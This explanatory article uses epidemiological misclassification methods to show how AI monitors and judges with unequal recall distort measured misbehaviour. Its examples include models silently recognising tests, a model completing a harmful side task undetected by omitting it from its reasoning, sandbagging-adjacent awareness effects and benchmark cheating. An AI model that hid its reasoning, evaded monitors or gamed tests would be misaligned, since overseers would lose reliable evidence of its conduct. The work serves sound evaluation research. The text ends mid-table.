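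The estimated risk of influenza was 16% among people with a vaccination record and 20% among people without one. Taken at face value, these figures mean the vaccine reduced the risk by 20%. But about 22% of the people without a record had probably been vaccinated. Allowing for them widens the gap in risk from 4 percentage points to about 5 and raises the estimated effectiveness to 24%. The correction is modest, even though more than half the population was vaccinated, because the register's recall was fairly high. The correction depends on the survey being right and on recall being the same at other ages.

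Prescription records can have larger gaps. Cepeda, Fife and colleagues (2017), in *Quantification of missing prescriptions in commercial claims databases*, linked a US insurance database to pharmacy data for 1.4 million people who took any of four kinds of medicine. The insurance database had none of the relevant prescriptions for 19% of these people, and for 40% of those aged 65 and over. Cepeda and colleagues then considered a hypothetical study with equal numbers of exposed and unexposed people and a drug that doubles a risk. Missing 20% of the exposed people would reduce the measured ratio from 2 to about 1.7, and they put it at 1.5 if 40% were missing. The ratio in Whitcomb and Naimi's simulation was higher, at 1.85, even with 60% missing, because exposure was much rarer in that simulation.

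### When the flagged cases are not typical

These calculations are valid only if the recorded cases resemble the missing ones, which Cepeda and colleagues give a reason to doubt. Patients who buy cheap generic drugs without using their insurance often leave no claim, and earlier research on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, had found that sicker patients did this more often. People with recorded prescriptions could therefore be healthier than others on the same drugs, and any comparison of their later health would reflect that difference.

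The measured gap can be too large when the flagged runs don't represent all aware runs. Suppose the judge with 20% recall catches only the runs whose reasoning states outright that this is a test. Those runs misbehave 2% of the time, while the other aware runs misbehave 10% of the time, the same rate as unaware runs. The measured gap is then 8 points. But the misbehaviour rate over all aware runs is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10%, or 8.4%, so the true gap is 1.6 points. The comparison overstates the effect of awareness fivefold, however common awareness is.

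The gap can also change direction. Suppose aware runs that mention the test misbehave 10% of the time and silent ones never misbehave, so that aware runs misbehave 2% of the time on average. If half of all runs are aware, the measured rates are 10% for flagged runs and 5.6% for unflagged ones. Awareness would then seem to worsen behaviour, although it improves it.

Flagged runs differ among themselves. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning that treats the prompt as a test of ability, such as following instructions, from reasoning that treats it as a test of the model's boundaries. For Qwen3-32B, a model with publicly available weights, compliance on a set of safety prompts called Fortress was 24 to 46 points higher in runs with the first kind of reasoning than in runs with the second. A judge that spotted one kind better than the other would change the measured behaviour of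 the flagged group, even if the model stayed the same.

### Verbalised awareness and behaviour

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether verbalised awareness, meaning awareness that a model puts into words, affects behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom's *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* used a judge model to flag runs whose reasoning explicitly considered a possible evaluation, then compared them with unflagged runs across about 19 safety benchmarks. The study came from Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, a later post that reused the study's judge and some of its benchmarks, about 3–6% of runs mentioned a possible evaluation, and these runs refused harmful requests 3 to 18 points more often than the others.

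Even at the top of both ranges, the flagged runs would raise a model's overall refusal rate by only about 1 point, since 6% of 18 points is about 1.1. The increase could be much larger if the model was also aware in many unflagged runs without stating it, and refused more often in them for the same reason.

Instead of sorting the reasoning of open-weight models, Knecht and colleagues changed it by injecting or removing statements of awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the effect on the models' answers as at most small.

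Low recall could make Aranguri and Bloom's gap too small. How much too small depends on how many aware runs the judge missed, and the low share of flagged runs doesn't settle that. Suppose the judge flags 5% of runs, all correctly, and measures a gap of 10 points. If the flagged runs are typical of aware ones, the true gap is

- 10.6 points if recall is 50%, so that 10% of runs are aware
- 12.7 points if recall is 20%, so that 25% are aware
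- 19 points if recall is 10%, so that half are aware.

Donnelly and colleagues treat the rate of verbalised awareness as a lower bound on the true rate, and the gap between the two can depend on the setting. In *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, models trained to show a sign of awareness verbalised nearly all of their awareness by default, but could show considerable unverbalised awareness when told to answer without reasoning first.

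Silent awareness could also weaken the effect that Knecht and colleagues found. If a model has already recognised the test, adding a sentence that says so may change little, and removing a sentence may leave the recognition in place. Suppose 40% of unflagged runs are silently aware, and an injected statement makes an unaware run behave like an aware one. Injection then changes behaviour in only 60% of the unflagged runs, so it produces 60% of the true gap. Comparing flagged with unflagged runs also produces 60% of the true gap, because the NPV is 60%. Low recall alone therefore can't explain why one method finds a sizeable gap and the other finds almost none.

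The choice of prompts is a better candidate explanation. Some prompts make a model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse, so flagged runs would refuse more often even if the suspicion had no effect. The post on OLMo 3, a family of open models, therefore compared flagged and unflagged runs of the same Fortress question. Flagged runs still refused modestly more often, and this gap tended to grow during the final stage of training, although it varied a lot. This comparison removes differences between prompts, but the model may still dwell on how harmful the request is in some runs of a prompt and not others, which could lead it both to mention a test and to refuse.

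Adding or removing statements about being tested has a small effect, and evidence from inside a model also suggests that the statements themselves have little influence on refusals. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) located neurons in the reasoning model QwQ-32B whose activity differs when it writes about being tested. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their average level for other text almost eliminated mentions of a test. Refusals also fell, even in runs without any such mention, and the loss of these mentions explained only 4–10% of the fall.

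Some of the change in unflagged runs may have nothing to do with silent awareness of a test, because the same neurons also push directly towards refusal. When Feng and colleagues preserved that part of the neurons' output, about half of the fall in refusals disappeared, while mentions of a test remained rare.

Researchers can't yet reliably re-sort the runs by reading awareness from a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested probes, simple classifiers applied to that activity, on six open-weight models. The probes could tell test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. But on 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, their scores correlated only weakly with a judge's ratings of what the models wrote (below 0.19 at every layer of every model). The judge may have missed awareness that the models didn't express,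 or the probes may have picked up features of test prompts that the models did not treat as signs of a test.

Not all experiments that edit reasoning find small effects. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work by Schoen and colleagues (2025), in which adding or removing evaluation-aware reasoning changed how often models took covert actions. Awareness may well affect covert action and the refusal of harmful requests to different degrees.

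## When recall differs between the compared groups

A monitor that reads the transcripts of two AI models may catch 30% of one model's misbehaviour and 60% of the other's. Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification. It can reverse the gap between the models, or create one between models that misbehave equally often, whereas error rates that are the same for both models normally shrink the gap but keep its direction. The measured rates alone don't show whether a gap has been reversed or created in this way.

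### The three parts of a measured gap

Models A and B still misbehave in 20% and 10% of their runs, but the monitor now has a separate recall, false-positive rate and J for each of them:

measured rate of A = false-positive rate on A + J on A × true rate of A

measured rate of B = false-positive rate on B + J on B × true rate of B.

Subtracting one line from the other no longer makes the false-positive rates cancel or leaves a single J to factor out. The difference can still be split exactly:

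measured gap = average J × true gap + average true rate × difference in J + difference in false-positive rates.

The averages are unweighted averages of the two models' values, and every difference is A's value minus B's. Average J × true gap is the part an evaluator wants. The rest arises only because the monitor's error rates differ between the two models. The table gives the parts in percentage points.

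| Recall on A and B | False-positive rate on A and B | Average J × true gap | Average true rate × difference in J | Difference in false-positive rates | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30% | 0%, 0% | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 30%, 60% | 0%, 0% | 4.5 | −4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 30%, 70% | 0%, 0% | 5.0 | −6.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 60%, 30% | 0%, 0% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 30%, 30% | 5%, 2% | 2.65 | −0.45 | 3.0 | 5.2 |

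Suppose model A misbehaves in 20% of runs and model B in 10%. If the monitor catches 30% of A's misbehaviour and 60% of B's, it flags 6% of each model's runs, and the measured gap is zero. If it catches 70% of B's instead, it flags 7% of B's runs, so A looks slightly better than B although it is worse. If the monitor catches 60% of A's misbehaviour and 30% of B's, the measured gap is 9 points, which is close to the true gap of 10 only by coincidence. The monitor then flags A four times as often as B, although A misbehaves only twice as often.

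With perfect specificity, J is simply recall, and dividing one measured rate by the other gives

measured ratio = true ratio × (recall on A ÷ recall on B).

The ranking therefore reverses when recall on the better-behaved model exceeds recall on the other by a larger factor than the true ratio. The true ratio here is 2, so B looks worse if recall on B is more than twice recall on A. If the false-positive rates are equal but above zero, the ranking reverses when the ratio of the J values exceeds the true ratio. For example, recalls of 30% on A and 60% on B would produce equal flag rates if there were no false positives. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the J values are 0.25 and 0.55, a ratio of 2.2, and the monitor flags 10% of A's runs and 10.5% of B's.

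High recall limits the distortion even when recall differs between groups. If a monitor with perfect specificity catches at least 80% of each model's misbehaviour, the ratio of recalls must lie between 0.8 and 1.25, so a measured twofold difference means a true ratio of at least 1.6. If the evaluator knows only that recall is at least 10% on each model, the ratio of recalls could be anything from 0.1 to 10, and the true difference could be fivefold in the opposite direction.

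Unequal recall can produce a statistically significant difference between models that misbehave equally often. If A and B both misbehaved in 20% of runs, recalls of 30% and 60% would give measured rates of 6% and 12%. With about 350 runs per model, an evaluator would find a significant difference 80% of the time, compared with 5% if the error rates were equal. With 1,000 runs per model, the evaluator would almost always find one.

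### How little inequality is enough

Jurek, Greenland and Maldonado (2008) warned in *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* that nearly equal error rates do not guarantee a bias towards zero. The two-model case shows why. If A misbehaves in 20% of runs and B in 18%, a monitor with 95% recall on both and no false alarms measures 19% and 17.1%, so the 2-point gap shrinks to 1.9. Lowering recall on B by one point, to 94%, reduces B's measured rate to 16.9%, and the measured gap becomes about 2.1 points, which overestimates the true gap.

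The paper advises against assuming exactly equal error rates unless equality follows logically from the facts. Equality would follow if, for instance, the only source of error was a software fault that deleted a random half of all transcripts, whichever model wrote them. Using the same judge with the same instructions does not justify the assumption.

Unequal false-positive rates usually matter more than unequal recall. Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference Between Two*, examined realistic error levels for medical screening. False-positive rates, and especially the difference between them, accounted for most of the bias. The three-part split explains this result. Because J is recall minus the false-positive rate, the two parts that come from unequal errors can be rewritten as

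average true rate × difference in recall + (1 − average true rate) × difference in false-positive rates.

For A and B, with true rates of 20% and 10%, the average true rate is 15%. A one-point difference in recall therefore moves the measured gap by 0.15 points, while a one-point difference in false-positive rates moves it by 0.85 points. If the average true rate were 1%, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.99. The recall difference has the larger effect only when the average true rate is above 50%.

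When there are no true cases, the measured gap is just the difference in false-positive rates. This may have happened in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026), which tested whether AI models sabotage safety research. A model grader flagged a small share of transcripts from four models as sabotage. Human reviewers read a subset of the flagged transcripts and judged every one to be a false positive, mostly because the model had given reasonable grounds for a suboptimal choice. If the unread flags were also false, ranking the models by flags would have ranked them by how often the grader misclassified their innocent choices as sabotage.

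*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* uses simulations to show how unequal recall affects estimates when a test is good. Each simulated study had 10,000 people, with a true infection rate of 20% among the unvaccinated, and compared the odds of a positive test in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. In one set of scenarios, the test caught 97.5% of infections in vaccinated people and 92.5% in unvaccinated people. With perfect specificity, the median estimated odds ratio was 9% above the true one, so the vaccine looked slightly less effective than it was. When the two recalls were swapped, the median estimate was 4% below the true odds ratio.

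These errors are small because the recalls differ by only five percentage points, a factor of 1.05. Lowering specificity from 100% to 99% had a larger effect. The median odds ratio was then 8% to 38% too high in the scenarios with unequal recall, even those where the difference in recall alone would have made the vaccine look better than it was.

### The same detector on a different mix of cases

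A detector can have different recall on two models even if its instructions and threshold stay the same. One reason is that some forms of misbehaviour are easier to detect than others, as with the severe and moderate tuberculosis cases in Neyman's analysis, and the two models may produce them in different proportions. Medical researchers call the resulting change in a test's performance a spectrum effect.

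Suppose an older and a newer model both misbehave in 10% of runs. A monitor catches 90% of overt misbehaviour and 20% of subtle misbehaviour, whichever model produced it, and never flags a clean run. Overt cases make up 80% of the older model's misbehaviour and 20% of the newer model's.

| Share of all runs | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Overt misbehaviour | 8% | 2% |
| Subtle misbehaviour | 2% | 8% |
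| Overt misbehaviour that the monitor flags | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Subtle misbehaviour that the monitor flags | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Measured rate | 7.6% | 3.4% |

Recall is 76% on the older model and 34% on the newer one. A developer who compared the measured rates would conclude that misbehaviour had fallen by more than half, even though the newer model misbehaves just as often.

If the mix of flagged cases differs greatly between two models, equal recall is a poor assumption. Overt cases make up 95% of the flags on the older model but only 53% on the newer one. An evaluator could notice this shift without knowing the monitor's recall by reading a sample of flagged runs and sorting them by how obvious they are.

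There is some evidence that recall varies this much between kinds of misbehaviour. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples, half of them containing misbehaviour. The monitors missed least when a model openly broke a safety rule, for example by helping with a harmful request or writing insecure code. They missed many cases in which a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, had led the model towards a wrong conclusion, although they raised few false alarms on those tasks. Results on specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in a task instead of doing it as intended) fell in between and varied widely between monitors.

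Two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour would therefore get different measured rates if one mostly broke safety rules and the other mostly yielded to cues. The benchmark may also overstate how well the monitors perform, because Yang and colleagues kept only examples for which they could establish a clear contrast between benign and bad behaviour, and real cases are often less clear.

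Changing the monitor's instructions can also change the recall gap. When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence for each accusation, the monitors missed noticeably fewer open safety violations, but their false alarms on that kind of task rose sharply. The requirement helped little with cue-driven errors, perhaps because no single passage contains the error. An evaluator who adopted this requirement to raise recall could therefore widen the gap between two models that misbehave in different ways.

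### Detectors tuned on familiar misbehaviour

Developers can train a monitor only on misbehaviour they already know about, which often means the misbehaviour of earlier models. Yang and colleagues tested how well such training carries over to other kinds of misbehaviour by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to detect insecure code. Its miss rate on that task fell from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. But the trained monitor missed 86% of cases of specification gaming in coding tasks.

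Suppose this monitor checked two models that each misbehave in 10% of runs, one by writing insecure code and the other by gaming its coding tasks. Ignoring false alarms, it would flag 10% of the first model's runs and 1.4% of the second's, a sevenfold difference between models with equal true rates. A team that had tested the monitor only on insecure code would not expect this error, because they would think the monitor was nearly perfect.

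Even a monitor trained on the whole corpus of about 154,000 samples missed 70% of specification gaming in the test, compared with 49% for the untrained model. A monitor trained on cue-driven errors in question answering had low miss rates almost everywhere, but only because it flagged most samples, with false-alarm rates from 64% to 93%.

Although these experiments varied the type of misbehaviour rather than the model generation, they give a reason to distrust a decline in misbehaviour measured by a monitor built around older models. A new model may misbehave less, or it may misbehave in ways that the monitor's training data did not include.

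### What a model writes down

Many monitors look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, so their recall depends on how much of the relevant thinking the model writes down. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on questions with and without a nudge towards a particular answer. One task was to choose between everyday options, such as two flights. In the implicit version, the prompt might mention in passing that people had criticised one airline's treatment of its workers. In the explicit version, the user told the model to act on that detail and hide that it had done so.

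A GPT-5 monitor, told which nudge to look for, then read the reasoning. Among the everyday choices that changed after the nudge, it detected the influence in 62% of explicit cases but only 16% of implicit ones. The instruction to hide something made the influence easier to detect because the models tended to discuss the instruction in their reasoning. A monitor's recall on models that follow instructions to deceive may therefore poorly predict its recall on influences that nobody mentions.

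The size of the difference depended on the task. When models rated things such as essays and job candidates, detection was 68% for explicit nudges and 57% for implicit ones. When models chose a software library for a coding task, the rates were 94% and 93%, probably near the most this monitor could achieve.

Recall also varied between models on the same task. In one experiment, the correct answers to a series of example questions always appeared in the same position, and some models followed the pattern on a new question. The monitor detected this influence in 75% of the changed answers from Grok 3 Mini, but in an average of only 5% of those from the other six models. Two models that followed the pattern equally often could thus appear to differ by a factor of 15 in how often they followed it.

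Those figures are somewhat uncertain because the questions were very hard, and some answers may have changed by chance, with no influence for the monitor to find. For the three Claude models, the monitor also saw only a summary of the reasoning, because Anthropic's interface does not provide the full text. But three of the other four models had low detection rates even though the monitor saw their full reasoning, so the summaries can't explain the whole difference.

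Even a harmless change in instructions can widen the gap in recall between models. Duzan and Stickland added a system prompt that asked models to acknowledge non-technical considerations briefly and then base their choice of library on technical analysis. Detection fell from 74% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 100% to 97% for GLM-4.7. If both models had been influenced equally often, their measured rates would have differed by a factor of about 1.4 before the change and about 4.4 after it, even though both had the same prompt and monitor.

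Recall also depends on how much of a model's reasoning the judge can read. Souly and colleagues recorded no case in which GPT-5 mentioned that it might be in a test, while the Claude models in the same study did so in some runs. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5, which also wrote less text when it used tools. A judge cannot detect thoughts that are missing from the text it receives, so GPT-5's rate of zero is not evidence that it recognised the tests less often.

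Successive models from one developer can differ in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an experiment in which a model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. With extended reasoning on, Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning in 74% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 26%. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts, significantly more often than earlier models.

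With extended reasoning turned off, the order reversed. Opus 4.6 succeeded undetected in 16% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 26%. These rates reflect ability as well as missed detections, since a model must also complete the side task to count as a success. Still, the reversal suggests that Opus 4.6's advantage with extended reasoning came from what it left out of that reasoning. An evaluator could reach opposite conclusions about which model is stealthier, depending on whether the models used extended reasoning.

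Training can reduce what a model writes about a test without removing its ability to recognise the test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the original model described the prompt as a test question in 43% of runs. The retrained model did so in 20%, yet it added the symbol to almost every answer when a system prompt identified it as the kind of model that uses the symbol. It also added the symbol in about 15% of ordinary conversations, although some of these may have looked like tests. The researchers suppressed the statements on purpose. It is harder to establish whether ordinary training has the same effect, as the Claude models show.

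### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing an early version. The tests simulated work as a research assistant at an AI company and gave the model opportunities to sabotage safety research. The institute found no sabotage. It also measured whether the model recognised the simulations. Anthropic published the results alongside those for two earlier models.

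| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested without a prompt to do so | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognises a single test interaction when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, spontaneous mentions fell by almost four-fifths, while recognition on request rose more than threefold. If the answers on request gave the true rate of awareness, and every spontaneous mention came from an aware run, then mentions would have revealed 88% of Opus 4.5's awareness (11.0 ÷ 12.5) but only 5% of Opus 4.6's (2.3 ÷ 45.5). That difference in recall would be far larger than needed to reverse the order of the two models.

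However, asking the model is an imperfect detector too. Donnelly and colleagues point out that the question changes the input, so the answer doesn't establish whether the model recognised the test while it was working. In the institute's earlier study of Opus 4.5, Souly and colleagues loaded a finished conversation into the model's context and asked whether it came from an evaluation. Seeing the entire conversation, or being asked about a test, could prompt a suspicion that the model did not have during the task. A model could also suspect a test during the task and deny it later.

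The published results also lack a false-alarm rate for the question about single interactions. A model that called everything an evaluation would recognise 100% of tests. Interpreting the rise from 12.5% to 45.5% therefore requires knowing how often each model also called real work an evaluation.

Comparing pairs avoids this problem, because the model must choose one of two conversations and guessing gives 50%. The improvement on that measure is much smaller, from 72% to 80%. Signal detection theory can roughly reconcile the two results, because it separates an observer's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to answer "yes". Under its simplest model, and if both tests used similar conversations, the results imply false-alarm rates of about 2% for Opus 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.6. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, Opus 4.6 would have recognised only about 22% of single tests. That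 is still more than Opus 4.5's 12.5%, but most of the published rise could come from a greater readiness to answer "evaluation".

The pairs may have favoured some models over others. In the institute's earlier study, the real conversations all came from Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from whichever model was judging. Opus 4.5 could therefore have identified the simulated conversation by recognising its own writing style. Sonnet 4.5 had no such clue, because it had written both conversations. If the later test used the same design, this difference could help explain why Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, and part of Opus 4.6's success might reflect self-recognition.

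Spontaneous mentions are also an imperfect measure. In the earlier study, a language model searched the transcripts for them, and people then reviewed what it flagged. Their review can remove false positives but cannot find mentions the search missed. The search also counted purely hypothetical remarks and suspicions that the user was being manipulative. A model often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned confidently as if the situation was real. Some of the fall from 11.0% to 2.3% could therefore reflect fewer passing remarks, even if the model's beliefs didn't change.

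The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In the earlier study, a preview version of Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. The two models were 14 to 19 points apart in that study but only 0.4 points apart in the later test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, saw high levels of verbalised awareness of being tested in early versions of Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment of the model because of this. So the finding that Opus 4.6 seldom mentions tests may hold only for some kinds of test.

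Anthropic looked for further evidence inside the model with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Researchers applied it to transcripts of a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail. The oracle's descriptions often mentioned a test, even when the transcript did not. When the researchers suppressed an internal pattern associated with testing, the model almost stopped mentioning tests in its text, but the oracle's descriptions still indicated awareness of being tested at a fairly high rate.

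This result supports the idea of silent awareness, but the scoring rule was generous. The researchers sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the model as aware if the description of any one point suggested awareness. If each description independently had a 2% chance of being a false alarm, this rule would mislabel about 64% of the transcripts in which the model was unaware. The scenario was also one of Anthropic's less realistic ones, so a high rate of awareness there may not hold in more realistic tests.

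Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 is good at distinguishing tests from real use but not consistently forthright about it. The direction is plausible, because recognition rose on both measures that involved a question. The drop in recall from 88% to 5% is much less secure, because every number behind it comes from an instrument with unknown errors. But the fall in mentions is not evidence that the newer model recognises fewer tests. Donnelly and colleagues make the same point about verbalised rates in general, which can fall either because models are less aware or because they are still aware but no longer say so.

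### Undetected cheating raises scores

Low recall can also distort measures of what a model is able to do. Some models pass a task by cheating, for instance by finding a leaked answer online. Evaluators usually try to detect such cases and count them as failures. If they never mistake an honest solution for a cheat, then

measured success = honest success + (1 − recall) × cheated success,

where cheated success is the share of all tasks that the model passes by cheating. Every missed cheat counts as a success.

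Suppose two models each solve 50% of tasks honestly and pass another 20% by cheating, and detected cheating counts as failure. If the detector has 80% recall on the older model and 30% on the newer one, the older model scores 54% and the newer one 64%. Their measured cheating rates are 16% and 6%. The newer model would look more capable and more honest, although the two models solve tasks and cheat at the same rates.

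Models can be ranked wrongly even when recall is equal, because they may cheat at different rates. Suppose one model solves 60% of tasks honestly and passes 5% by cheating, while another solves 50% honestly and passes 30% by cheating. If recall is 50% for both and undetected cheating counts as success, they score 62.5% and 65%, so the less capable model scores higher. The order is correct only if recall is above 60%.

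The score also depends on what evaluators do with the cheats they find. Anthropic revised two of Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a web search test, after an improved detector found unintended solutions that the original had missed. For the single-agent score, the detector found 3 more cases. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent score, it found 11 more. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems. The model got 8 of them right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

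The two scores fell by the same 0.24 points, even though one run had almost four times as many flagged cases. If Anthropic had marked all 11 flagged cases in the multi-agent run as wrong, that run's score would have been about 85.9%, and the measured advantage of using several agents would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8.

Both treatments are defensible, but they measure different things. Rerunning a problem with the leak blocked measures whether the model can solve it honestly, which it could in 8 of the 11 cases. Marking the original answer as wrong measures how often the model solved problems honestly in the original run. A comparison between two models or settings should use the same treatment for both.

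A fair comparison also needs the same detector on both sides. Anthropic used its improved detector to re-check only the best-scoring single-agent setting, so its other single-agent scores still depend on the original detector. The resulting error is probably small, since the improved detector found only three extra cases in the setting it re-checked. But if a developer upgrades its cheating detector between two models without rescoring the older one, the older model's score will still include credit for cheating that the new detector would catch in the newer model.

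## Measuring a detector's recall

Calculating recall requires knowing how many true cases the detector missed. These are all among the items it did not flag, which reviewers usually have no reason to read. If reviewers check 100 flagged transcripts and confirm 80, they know that precision is 80%. They still can't calculate recall, because the detector could have missed no true cases or thousands.

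### Reading the unflagged cases

Medical studies often have this problem because doctors rarely order an invasive follow-up test for someone whose first test was normal. If analysts then treat the patients who had both tests as typical of all patients, they overestimate recall and underestimate specificity, an error known as verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had verification bias that their authors had not recognised.

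Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the error with a hypothetical cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans. Biopsies of 75 of these find 50 cancers. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have biopsies, which find 5 cancers. Among patients with biopsies, recall is 50 out of 55, or 91%. But the 5 missed cancers came from a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so that whole group probably contains about 50. Scaling up both groups this way lowers estimated recall to 57% and raises estimated specificity from 58% to 91%.

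The correction assumes that, among patients with normal scans, those who had a biopsy resemble those who did not. According to *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), whether a result is missing can depend on the first test's result and on other recorded characteristics, as long as the analysis accounts for them. If doctors chose patients for biopsy because of unrecorded symptoms, the corrected figure would still be wrong.

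Choosing unflagged cases at random removes the need for this assumption. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, propose reviewing every flagged case and a random sample of the others. The calculation is then

estimated missed cases = number unflagged × (true cases found in the sample ÷ sample size)

estimated recall = confirmed flags ÷ (confirmed flags + estimated missed cases).

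Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers confirm 80. They also read 200 of the 9,900 unflagged transcripts and find 2 true cases. That 1% rate implies about 99 missed cases among all the unflagged transcripts, and a recall of 80 ÷ (80 + 99), or 45%. Pooling the reviewed transcripts without scaling up the unflagged sample would give 80 ÷ 82, or 98%.

The estimate of 45% is very uncertain. For 2 true cases among 200 transcripts, the exact 95% interval is about 0.1% to 3.6%, which corresponds to 12 to 353 missed cases among all the unflagged transcripts. Recall could therefore be roughly 18% to 87%. The approximate formula that Tang and colleagues use gives 17% to 76%. The two methods disagree about the upper limit because two cases are too few to estimate it well. If reviewers read 2,000 unflagged transcripts and found 20 true cases, the exact interval for recall would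 narrow to about 34% to 57%.

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many missed cases reviewers find. In the screening example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected recall from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a study of a self-administered test for cervical cancer that reported 100% recall among 435 participants. Its follow-up examinations found no missed cases, and finding just one would have lowered the estimate to 70%. The estimate from a heart scan study that found 32 missed cases was much more stable. Its corrected recall was 65%, and finding 25 or 40 missed cases instead would have changed that by only about 3 percentage points.

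Recall can be well below 100% even when a check finds no missed cases. If the 200 unflagged transcripts had contained no true cases, the exact bound from Tang and colleagues would still allow up to 179 missed cases among the 9,900, and a recall as low as 31%.

Donnelly and colleagues checked their judge of verbalised evaluation awareness on 50 reasoning traces, of which it had flagged 35. A human annotator confirmed 32 of the flags and found no awareness in the 15 unflagged traces. Recall in this sample is 100%, but finding no misses in 15 traces is compatible with awareness being present in 22% of unflagged traces. If the judge flagged 15% of all traces with the same precision, its recall could be as low as 43%. The researchers chose the sample to test agreement on the kinds of cases the judge flags, and it is much less informative about the cases the judge misses.

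Reviewers can learn more from the same number of transcripts if the detector gives each one a suspicion score. Suppose 900 unflagged transcripts score just below the threshold and contain 90 of the 99 missed cases, while the other 9,000 contain only 9. Reading 100 from each group, rather than 200 at random, would reduce the standard error of the estimated number of missed cases from 69 to 38. Tang and colleagues start with a random pilot sample and switch to uneven sampling only if the pilot suggests a worthwhile gain. In their simulations, this helped when missed cases clustered at particular scores and made little difference when the scores were uninformative. Reviewers still need to sample the low-scoring group, because it contains the missed cases that the detector scored as least suspicious.

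These calculations also assume that the reviewers are right. If they found only half the true cases in the unflagged sample, it contains 4 rather than 2, and recall is 29% instead of 45%. If they wrongly counted one of the 2 as a true case, recall is 62%. Reviewers may also read flagged transcripts more carefully than unflagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both recall and specificity look too high. Its example is a lung scan study in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. Mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts, and hiding which ones the detector flagged, should make reviewers treat them more equally.

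When evaluators compare two AI models, they need a separate sample of unflagged items from each. A pooled sample would estimate an average recall and hide any difference in recall between the models.

### Inserting known faults

Random sampling requires more reading when true cases are rare. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 known true cases are enough to estimate a recall of 85% to within about 8.5 percentage points. If 1% of transcripts contain a true case, finding 100 by random sampling means reading about 10,000 transcripts.

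Evaluators can instead create true cases by inserting known faults into correct runs and counting how many the detector catches. Software engineers have done this with programs since the 1970s. This avoids searching for missed cases, but the share of inserted faults that a detector flags can be badly misleading by itself.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handled refund requests correctly, using tools to look up orders, check eligibility and issue refunds. Software then changed one step and replayed the run, so each fault had a known location and a matching run without the fault. The test set had 400 trajectories, or complete records of a run: 100 clean ones and 50 with each of six kinds of fault.

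Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. For example, the agent might issue the right refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. One judge was given only the customer's request and the reply, so it could not detect these faults. Another judge used the same language model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, but was given every step and instructed to check each one.

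The paired difference in the table is the share of faulty runs that the judge flagged minus the share of their faultless originals that it flagged. The difference omits 49 faults whose originals were not in the test set.

| Fault | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: paired difference, in points | Step-checking judge: recall | Step-checking judge: paired difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
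| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
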